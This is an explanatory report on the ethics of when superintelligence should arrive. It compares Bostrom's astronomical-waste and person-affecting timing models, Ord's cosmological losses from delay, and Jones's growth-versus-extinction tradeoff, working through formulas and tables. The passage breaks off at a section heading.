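# Should a transformed future come sooner or later? How AI changes the reasons

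## What the timing question asks, and where AI enters it

The timing question in ethics and public policy is whether it would be better for machines that far exceed human ability to arrive soon or for the world to take longer to build them. Philosophers had worked on closely related problems, such as what is lost by delaying technological progress, for more than twenty years before the heads of AI companies began to argue in public about how fast their companies should move. The answer depends largely on which of two cases describes the world.

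In the simpler case, a good future is coming anyway, and the only choice is when it arrives. Suppose AI will bring cheap energy, cures for most diseases and an end to poverty whether it arrives in 2035 or 2055, and life afterwards will run the same course from either date. Then choosing the later date means twenty more years of illness and poverty with no benefit.

In the harder case, the date also affects which future comes. Suppose that in 2035 a few firms, racing one another, hand most of the world's work to systems that nobody understands well, and one firm gains power that no later generation can take back. Suppose too that by 2055 engineers would have understood those systems and governments would have agreed on who may control them. Waiting would lose the same twenty years as before, but it would also lead to a better future, and that improvement might be worth far more than the lost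 years. If the world of 2055 were instead more divided or more cruel than the world of 2035, waiting would both lose the twenty years and lead to a worse future.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes the kind of effect in the harder case as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". The paper is about progress in general, but AI makes the distinction pressing because its arrival might determine both when a transformed future comes and what that future is like.

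### The basic terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A system that designs drugs, drafts treaties and runs companies better than the people who now do so would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not. The *AI transition* is the period in which AI takes over most intellectual work and may determine humanity's long-run course.

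That course is the *long-run trajectory*, meaning how the value of civilisation unfolds from now to its end. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord draws it as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value of each moment as the height, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. For a classical utilitarian, the height is the happiness at that moment minus the suffering. Someone with other values can count knowledge, art or equality, provided that value adds up over time. An *advancement*, in Ord's terms, moves the whole curve earlier without changing its shape, as when every later discovery comes a year sooner. A *trajectory change* is a lasting change in where civilisation is going, such as a permanent end to war that would otherwise never have come.

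An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's value, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Avoiding one does not settle how good the future will be. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that people asked to imagine utopia may describe a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything we now want. That is a fair picture of a *first good future*, the earliest lasting outcome that most people would call good and that a civilisation could settle on once AI makes it possible. The *best future* is the most valuable outcome anyone could feasibly reach, and a near-best future has most of that value. A first good future may be far less valuable than the best one. For example, a rich and peaceful humanity might run its economy on digital minds that can suffer, and never ask whether they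 do. MacAskill distinguishes two things worth improving: *surviving*, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value, and *flourishing*, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it.

*Lock-in* would make such a gap permanent. It happens when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. So far, constitutions and empires have eventually ended, partly because the people who enforced them died. A regime enforced by AI systems, which do not age and can be copied exactly, might last indefinitely. Ord argues that if humanity's values lock in at some stage, better values beforehand could guide civilisation for millions of years.

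People also disagree about whose welfare counts. On a *person-affecting view*, what matters is the welfare of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the *impartial long-term view*, everyone's welfare counts equally whenever they live, including that of people who may never exist. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calls this view "impersonal". Suppose a sixty-year delay would raise the chance of a long and flourishing civilisation from 80% to 90%. On the impartial view, the delay is clearly worth it. But a woman who is fifty today would almost certainly die before seeing any of the benefits, and on a person-affecting view her loss, along with that of most people now living, is a major consideration against delay.

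### A simple accounting

The formula below compares the two cases. It is this report's own, meant as bookkeeping and not as a forecast:

V(T) = B(T) × S(T) × F(T) × R(T)

T is the date of the AI transition. V is the expected value of what follows, as a share of the best that humanity could reach starting today. The factors are:

- B, the chance of reaching date T without some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation;
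- S, the chance that the AI transition itself avoids catastrophe;
- F, the value of the resulting future, if there is one, as a share of the best;
- R, the share of cosmic resources still within reach.

B and S together correspond roughly to what MacAskill calls surviving, and F to what he calls flourishing. The factors multiply because each one scales the others. For example, a 50% chance of a future half as good as the best is worth a quarter as much as the best future.

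B shrinks with every year of waiting because the *background hazard*, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than the AI transition, accumulates. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait loses about 1% of V. R also shrinks, but only very slightly, as the expansion of space carries galaxies permanently out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this loss at about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of the volume we could still affect.

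In the simpler case, S and F do not depend on T, so V can only fall as T moves later, and earlier is always better. This is because each extra year of waiting adds another chance of never reaching the transformed future. Impatience plays no part, since the formula gives a happy year in the far future the same weight as a happy year now.

If S and F do depend on T, waiting has something to set against the loss. For small changes, the proportional change in a product is the sum of the proportional changes in its factors. So another year's wait raises V when

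g(S) + g(F) > h + r

where g(S) and g(F) are the proportional gains in S and F over the year, h is the background hazard and r is the proportional loss of resources. Parts of this rule have precedents. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard; that is the rule without F and R. Ord's cosmological paper has the part that Binder's model lacks. He observes that a year's delay in setting out for the stars would pay for itself if it improved either the chance of success or the quality of what civilisation achieved by one part in five billion.

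Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, based on figures that MacAskill uses for illustration and describes as close to his own views. Suppose also that each rises by 0.5% of its value in a year, S to 80.4% and F to 10.05%, and that the hazard is 0.1%.

| | Transition now | A year later, S and F unchanged | A year later, S and F each up by 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| S | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.804 |
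| F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1005 |
| R | 1 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |
| V | 0.0800 | 0.0799 | 0.0807 |

Waiting a year raises V by about 0.9%, which is two gains of 0.5% each minus a hazard of 0.1%. The loss of resources is five million times smaller than the hazard, too small to change this figure.

The 0.5% and the hazard are both invented figures, but the arithmetic shows how small a gain would be enough. If F stayed the same, S would only have to rise from 80% to 80.08% for the year to break even. But a hazard of 1% a year would almost exactly cancel the two gains in the example, so someone who thinks the world without superintelligence is very dangerous can accept every other number and still not want to wait. If S or F falls over time, its gain is negative and waiting is worse than in the simpler case.

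Gains like these also could not continue forever. S cannot exceed 1, and at 0.5% a year it would get there in about 45 years. At the same rate, F would take roughly 460 years to rise from 0.10 to 1. Real gains would presumably slow down long before that. On this accounting, waiting stops making sense when the combined gains have shrunk to the size of the hazard and the resource loss, which could happen after centuries, after a few years, or immediately.

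The formula leaves out the value of the years before T. On the impartial view, a few decades more or less of life as it is now hardly matter when millions of years lie ahead. On a person-affecting view the omission is serious, because by Bostrom's count 170,000 people die every day. One could adapt the formula to a single person by making B the chance that she is still alive at T. Bostrom's working assumption of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a constant risk of death of about 2.5% a year, which outweighs the two gains of 0.5% even if she shares fully in both. The same facts about AI can therefore favour waiting on the impartial view and hurrying on the person-affecting view.

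It also fails if F can be negative. In a stable tyranny that keeps vast numbers of minds in misery, a change in F from −0.10 to −0.05 would make the future less bad, but the rule for proportional gains would count it as a loss because F has halved in size. Even when F is positive, its proportional growth is uninformative if wonderful and terrible futures nearly cancel in the average, because F is then close to zero. MacAskill takes risks of astronomical suffering seriously but mostly sets them aside, and the accounting is restricted in the same way.

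### Why the pace of AI became a public question

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had needed only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Because these companies make their products largely out of code and experiments, AI had begun to help build its own successors. People disagreed about how much this sped up progress, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post of November 2026, lays out the argument. The writer Ramez Naam held that AI could still automate only short stretches of the research process, that returns were diminishing, and that progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed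 that perhaps 80% of the acceleration it found there was due to AI. METR's evidence is more direct, but it rests on data that outsiders cannot see and on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

By then the argument had spread beyond specialist blogs. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in November that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity did over the next year would matter greatly for the future. A member of Congress responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. At the end of the month Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence.

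Executives benefit when people believe their products will soon be very powerful, so talk of imminent superintelligence is also a kind of advertising. Still, they placed themselves in the harder of the two cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of AI risk depends on the choices people make, and rejects the picture of it as a dice roll with fixed odds of disaster. In the formula, this means we can change S. It doesn't follow that S rises with time, since people can use a delay badly.

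### Three views and three disputes

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that anyone who cares about the total welfare of all future people should put safety before speed, because a slightly better chance of reaching a transformed future outweighs a long delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers the question from the standpoint of people now alive and favours speed far more, because they have a limited number of years in which superintelligence could save them. In many of his models, they should accept considerable risk to get it in time. Another reason for patience draws on MacAskill's worry that a future can be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of the best. If the AI transition locks in whatever humanity happens to want at the time, there is a case for a *long reflection* first, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before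 making lasting choices.

These views differ on three questions of fact and value. The first is whether moving progress forward adds any value. The accounting implies that it does when S and F are fixed, but it leaves out the years that an advancement skips and does not address whether civilisation's end would also come earlier. The second is whether people could still improve an early good future after it arrived. If they could, F at an early date already includes much of the value that waiting was supposed to add, which weakens the case for a long reflection beforehand. The third is whether delay would make the later future better, or whether the extra years would bring more rivalry, worse values and less careful builders.

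## Safety before speed: why a short delay costs little in the long run

Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed begins with a calculation that seems to favour speed. He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, if a civilisation were able to settle it. Until settlement begins, the energy of its stars goes unused. Bostrom called the resulting loss of value *astronomical waste*.

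### The apparent case for haste

The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers had at least outlined by 2003, a planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ a second, or fewer. Bostrom assumed that a computer doing as much processing as a brain could give a simulated person experiences like ours, so the number of people who could be alive at once is

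10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Anyone who doubts that a person could exist in a computer can use the lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion (10¹³) fewer lives. Both estimates are cautious compared with an earlier one of 10⁴⁶ lives a century. Bostrom set that one aside because it assumed that a civilisation could exploit every physical process now running down, which no known technology comes close to doing.

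The lost lives are those of people who would never exist. On the impartial long-term view, their absence is a loss if their lives would have been happy. Bringing settlement forward by one second would then do more good than almost any charity, and a utilitarian who considered only this would put all her effort into speeding up technological progress.

### Why the conclusion reverses

Humanity could also lose those lives by dying out or permanently collapsing before it settled space. Bostrom compared this loss with the loss from delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, but any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades.

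To reproduce the arithmetic, let D be the number of years that a settled civilisation could last, with the same value in each year, and let p be the chance of getting there. The expected value is then proportional to p × D. A delay of d years that raises the chance by Δp changes this to (p + Δp) × (D − d), and the two are equal when

d = D × Δp ÷ (p + Δp)

If D is a billion years and the chance rises from 99% to 100%, the break-even delay d is ten million years, which is the least favourable case for waiting. If the chance rises from 50% to 51%, the extra percentage point is a larger share of the total, and d is nearly twenty million years. Bostrom could therefore claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than ten million years.

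The number of lives per second cancels out of the formula, because a larger possible population makes extinction and each second of delay worse in the same proportion. An estimate of 10¹³ therefore gives the same answer as one of 10²⁹.

Speed still matters. If two policies carry exactly the same risk, the faster one allows an enormous number of additional lives. But when speed and safety conflict, Bostrom's advice to utilitarians was to make reducing existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four". He already accepted that speed matters much more to someone who counts only the people now alive.

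Later writers have also used "astronomical waste" for the value humanity would lose by never settling space. Carl Shulman, for example, used it in 2012 for the loss if an asteroid suddenly wiped us out. *Astronomical stakes* is a clearer name for that loss, and it leaves "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay. A reader who confuses the two can reach the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion, because the loss from delay is a reason to hurry, while the loss from extinction is a reason to be careful.

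### The galaxies that slip out of reach

The arithmetic above treats the supply of galaxies as fixed, but it is shrinking. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and beyond a certain distance nothing we send out today, not even light, will ever arrive. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere inside it contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is about three times the fractional change in the radius:

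3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

This is the "one part in five billion" of the simple accounting. Ord's figures for longer delays are:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies in total, but the percentages hardly change for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

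Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, denied that these losses call for "a grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the share of our potential that we lose, and three galaxies a year is a tiny share of 20 billion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar answer in 2013 using very little astronomy. He argued that the universe is more than ten billion years old, so we should not expect its ordinary processes to destroy much more than a ten-billionth of what is valuable in a year.

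The starlight now going unused would also be a small loss to a civilisation that later learned to collect energy from black holes. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Ord adds that computation might take far less energy in a much colder universe, so a civilisation might choose to save most of its energy for later anyway, although other researchers have questioned the benefit.

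Current proposals to slow AI involve much shorter delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, to put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the plan would delay it by ten years and lose about 30 galaxies, or two billionths of the reachable total. Even if those ten years raised humanity's chance of survival by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, the gain would be about 500 times the loss.

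These figures rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. That model may be wrong. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) reviews recent measurements of distant galaxies and supernovae and finds a mild mismatch with the model when they are combined with data on the early universe. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no limit on how many galaxies we could reach, and we would lose even less by waiting. If dark energy instead grew denser, the expansion of space could one day tear apart galaxies and even atoms. If that were ten billion years away, a ten-year delay would use up a billionth of the time left. A decade would matter much only if the end were within a few thousand years.

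### Relaxing the assumptions

Bostrom assumed that value adds up across people, so that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. He noted that it is enough for some significant part of value to add up, even if other parts, such as diversity, grow more slowly as the population rises. Someone might reject even that and think a thousand flourishing galaxies hardly better than one. The case for safety over speed would then be stronger, because losing 30 distant galaxies would mean losing almost no value, while extinction would still mean losing all of it. But the claim that the far future outweighs the present would be weaker, because the illness and death that people suffer during a delay could matter as much as anything that comes later.

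The philosopher Nick Beckstead tried to support that claim without relying on a full utilitarian theory. His 2014 essay *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* uses an analogy with conservation work, whose importance depends on how many people's lives it will affect. By the same reasoning, shaping the long-term future matters roughly in proportion to the number of people who will live in it. The analogy works better for improving the lives of people who will exist than for making sure that they exist, and the case against extinction requires that both matter.

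Discounting weakens the case for delay far more. Pure time discounting counts welfare for less merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, each year of delay removes 1% of the value of everything that follows, so a percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of about one year instead of ten million. Even a rate of one in a million per year cuts the break-even delay to about 10,000 years. Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting, and for a ten-year delay it does. At 0.1% a year, that delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Utilitarians commonly reject pure discounting altogether, with good reason, since at 1% a year saving one life today would be about as good as saving 20,000 lives in a thousand years.

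One can also doubt that the future will be so long. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) points out that we have more than 200,000 years ahead of us if we last only as long as a typical mammal species, and perhaps a billion years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. The break-even delay shrinks in proportion:

| Length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years |
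| 200,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |

A delay of a few decades can be worthwhile even if nobody ever leaves the solar system. But the future could be very short if the danger never goes away. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity would last about six centuries on average, and lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only five or six years. Bostrom's argument depends on the danger falling at some point. It might fall once people live around too many stars for one disaster to reach them all, or once superintelligence helps prevent wars and engineered plagues, but we don't know that either will happen.

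The case for delay also requires that delay reduce existential risk. If it does not, earlier is better, as in the simpler case. *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* questions whether we can know this. On one version of the argument, we have no idea which of our present actions will turn out well or badly a billion years from now. On another, the expected effect of anything we can do is negligible at that distance. This is plausible for most actions, since the effects of a donation or a new law get lost among those of countless other causes. It is less plausible for extinction, because nothing that happens later would bring humanity back. It may be hard to tell whether ten more years of safety research would make extinction less likely, but that is a question about the next few decades.

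The argument also assumes that future lives will be worth living, and a critic can say this assumption is unjustified. Humans thrive only in fairly specific conditions, so large, random changes to how we live will probably be for the worse. New technology keeps bringing such changes because people have been better at inventing tools than at foreseeing their effects. For example, people who burned coal in eighteenth-century factories did not foresee its effect on the climate. If this pattern continues, we cannot predict whether people in the distant future will be happy or miserable, so a utilitarian should not give their existence astronomical weight.

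The best reply is in the 2003 paper, where Bostrom called the assumption weak, in the sense of undemanding. Most people already think that present lives are typically worth living, and a civilisation capable of settling a supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. This answers the worry that conditions would be too hostile for people, but a civilisation able to provide good conditions might not choose to. The objection therefore lowers the value of merely surviving, but it doesn't support haste, because people whose wisdom lags behind their technology have even more reason to develop that technology slowly.

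### How AI changes the calculation

In 2003 speed and safety could look like separate projects, with some people funding faster technology while others watched for asteroids, but superintelligence affects both. It could end the delay by supplying the technology for settling space, but it is also a main source of the danger. *The Precipice* puts total existential risk at one in six, and AI is the largest part of that, at one in ten. Bringing superintelligence forward therefore changes the chance of survival as well as the date of settlement, and any change in that chance is likely to matter far more than the galaxies lost through delay.

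Slower is not necessarily safer. A good superintelligence might protect us from other dangers, and we go without that protection while we wait. Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much risk this adds. He puts the total risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the risks are independent, that leaves about 7.4% a century from everything else, or 0.08% a year, so waiting ten years would carry a risk of roughly 0.8%. To make up for this, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI from 10% to about 9.3%. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements from 2020, and the calculation assumes that a successful superintelligence would end the other dangers at once. If those dangers would last just as long with superintelligence as without it, waiting would again add almost no risk.

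Delay could also be more dangerous than this. Bostrom now expects the risk from other sources to grow as new technologies appear. If that risk were twice as high during the ten years, the risk from AI would have to fall to about 8.6% to make up for it. Either target is modest if researchers use the time well, but they could easily miss it otherwise. Bostrom did not calculate the best date on the impartial view in his 2026 paper on timing, and he remarked that the calculation might never get done.

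The 2003 argument also barely addresses how good the future will be if humanity survives. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule treats a barely acceptable future and a superb one as equals. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that nothing in the original argument justifies this. A vast future makes any lasting improvement valuable, including changes to social norms or political systems that have no effect on whether humanity survives. By Bostrom's own arithmetic, a change that made a billion-year future one millionth better would be worth a delay of a thousand years.

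Bostrom replied to Beckstead that becoming stuck in a radically inferior state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that the concept works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad. He mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path on their own. If so, humanity would lose very little in the long run by reaching a transformed future early, provided it survives. Otherwise, a policy that only minimises the risk of catastrophe could lead to a safe future worth a small fraction of what was possible.

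## Speed for the sake of people now alive

In the last part of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considered a utilitarian who counts only people who already exist. A delay of ten million years would matter a great deal to her, because everyone she cares about would die within the first century or so. If future technology could give people very long and good lives, everyone alive today would gain enormously by surviving until it arrives. They could miss it because it comes too late or because a catastrophe comes first, so this utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety.

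Bostrom's 2026 working paper applies this weighing to superintelligence. It leaves out the impartial view, and Bostrom warns that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Risky surgery

People who want to halt AI often compare developing it to Russian roulette. Bostrom finds the comparison misleading, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence still die of cancer, heart disease and old age. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill her today. Without it, her risk on any single day is small, but the risk adds up, and she can expect to live only a few more months.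 She might reasonably wait if a better surgeon will soon be available, but she cannot wait long.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

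(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The figure is so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which is doubtful given how many people go without existing medicines. But this matters little, because the break-even risk would still be 94% if half of humanity got 1,400 years and the other half lived their usual 40.

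### How long to wait

The patient's real question is usually when to operate. Suppose the chance of disaster falls steadily as safety research advances. Bostrom shows that the wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- t* is the best number of years to wait;
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone;
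- r is the rate at which that chance falls (if it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly fall gives r ≈ 0.105);
- m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025;
- m₁ is her yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

If risk falls by 10% a year, (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. With an initial risk of 20%, the bracket is 1.07. Dividing its logarithm, 0.071, by r gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, the bracket is 2.68 and the wait is 9.4 years.

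The formula can be restated as a rule about how much risk to accept. Whatever the risk is at the start, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), which is 18.6% in this example. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But one person in forty would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which also comes to about two percentage points. Waiting any longer would lose more than it gained. People born during the wait would get the same launch date if they applied the rule with the same figures, so new births don't keep pushing the date back.

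The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for several rates of safety progress, along with the risk at which the rule says to launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
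| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, a few years remove nearly all of it, so there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, forty years of waiting would lower a 50% risk only to 48%, and someone waiting that long would probably die first. Long waits make sense only in between, when the danger starts high and research reduces it slowly but noticeably. In the extreme case where the initial risk is 99% and nothing lowers it, however, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

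The model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes that every living person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, starting now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. Most people now alive will die decades from now, and their death rate will rise as they age. If it averages 1% over the next decade, the rule is to launch when the risk reaches about 8%, rather than 18.6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is then more than eight years, rather than eight months. The general shape of the result stays the same after this correction, but the waits in the middle of the table are no longer very short.

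### Impatience, quality and the thousandth year of life

The first model gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year, which many people would not do. If someone discounts her future by 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years to her, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now or never then falls from 97% to about 44%. The paper's most quoted number therefore depends heavily on how much people value years of life that are centuries away.

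Bostrom adds discounting and two other refinements one at a time. With a 10% yearly fall in risk, the best waits are:

| Model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| And extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

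Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the transformed future, while death in the near future remains almost as bad as before. If safety research is also slow, the wait can become absurdly long. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 0.1% a year, it is 142 years, by which time nearly everyone in the calculation would have died. If the risk does not fall at all, the wait never ends.

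A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, with the same 3% discounting, a person facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should still wait about three and a half years, because a better life also makes it more important to survive the launch. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, so that a higher discount rate shortens the wait. When life afterwards is twice as good, raising the rate from 3% to 5% cuts this person's wait from 6.7 years to 5.7, since an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

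The last refinement accounts for people's ordinary caution about risking their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much, so the coin toss is a bad bet. Using this curve lengthens the wait by a year or two in the cases above. But economists estimated such curves for current human lifespans, and applying them to a life of 1,400 years is guesswork, because people might value the ninth century of life nearly as much as the first or hardly at all.

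### People who cannot wait

An average over everyone alive hides a conflict between them. For someone with ten years left, m₀ is 0.1. If the risk of a failed launch falls by 10% a year, then under the first model she should accept a launch as soon as that risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of death as low as the model assumes it would be after a successful launch, so a year's delay does not reduce her life expectancy. She should want to wait until the risk of a failed launch stops falling or she begins to age. People who are ill, poor or miserable have reason, like the old, to accept an earlier launch, since they would lose less if it failed and gain more if it succeeded.

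Many ethicists hold a *prioritarian* view, on which a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the worst off have the least to lose and are often the least able to wait. This includes people in poor countries, who are younger on average but still have fewer years left because their death rates are higher.

The result depends on what makes a person badly off. If people are badly off because they have few years left, the old have the strongest claim and the launch should come sooner. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. On this view, the old have already had their share, and a risky launch mainly threatens the young, who might never reach seventy. Bostrom accepts that the best date would then be significantly later.

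He rejects the full cup view because problems such as pain, loneliness and failing health may lead people to undervalue extra years in old age, and superintelligence could remove those problems. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but not that their extra years matter as much as a child's chance of growing up. A launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone puts every living child at risk of not growing up.

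Affection between generations does little to settle the conflict. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he might want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Wealth instead of years

In these models AI mainly offers longer life, but Bostrom also cites economist Chad Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which it offers economic growth. Jones imagines a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run a technology that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the planner's decision depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

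A simplified version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, each year of running it carries a 1% risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. A 10% rise in consumption then makes life about 1.7% better, which is more than the 1% risk, so the planner runs the technology. As people grow richer, further growth improves their lives by a smaller proportion. The planner should stop running it when a year's growth makes life only 1% better.

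| How extra consumption loses value | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount of welfare | after 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | after 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |

Both assumptions about welfare are common in economics. The first justifies accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction for the sake of growth, while the second justifies accepting hardly any risk.

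Jones also allows for AI reducing mortality, which greatly increases the risk his planner should accept. In the second row, even unlimited wealth could make life only one-sixth better, because each doubling of wealth adds so little. That would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%. If AI also doubled how long people live, the limit would rise to 57%. More money adds little to a rich person's life, but a longer life gives her more time to enjoy what she has, so Bostrom's high figures depend far more on medicine than on economic growth.

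The simplified version also assumes that growth stops when AI stops. If ordinary research would eventually make people just as rich, AI would only bring the wealth sooner, and the planner should accept less risk for it. Bostrom mentions Houlden's extension of Jones's model, which adds this kind of growth and the chance to make AI safer during a pause.

### Predictable benefits and speculative ones

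Bostrom assumes, for the sake of argument, that only people now alive count. Matthew Barnett defends speed more directly in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, arguing that predictable benefits to billions of people outweigh speculative effects on the very long run. We can reasonably expect faster progress in AI to bring cures and higher incomes sooner, but nobody can show that getting AI ten years later would make the world better a million years from now. Barnett's argument, like the washout argument, is compatible with believing that future people count.

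The argument works well against some reasons for delay, such as the claim that slower AI would give humanity slightly wiser values, which would then spread through the galaxy. That may be true, but it depends on a long chain of guesses, and the delay would harm people who are sick now.

The argument for speed for the sake of people now alive works much less well when the danger is extinction. If AI kills everyone in the 2030s, the victims include everyone the predictable benefits were supposed to help. Under Bostrom's formula, which gives no weight to the far future, the best wait is more than nine years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the risk were 1%, it would be best not to wait at all. So an advocate of speed who appeals to the interests of the living also has to show that the risk is low, or that delay would do little to reduce it.

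The benefits are also less predictable than the argument makes them seem. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten those steps, but the longer they still took, the less people would gain from an early launch.

### Objections to the argument

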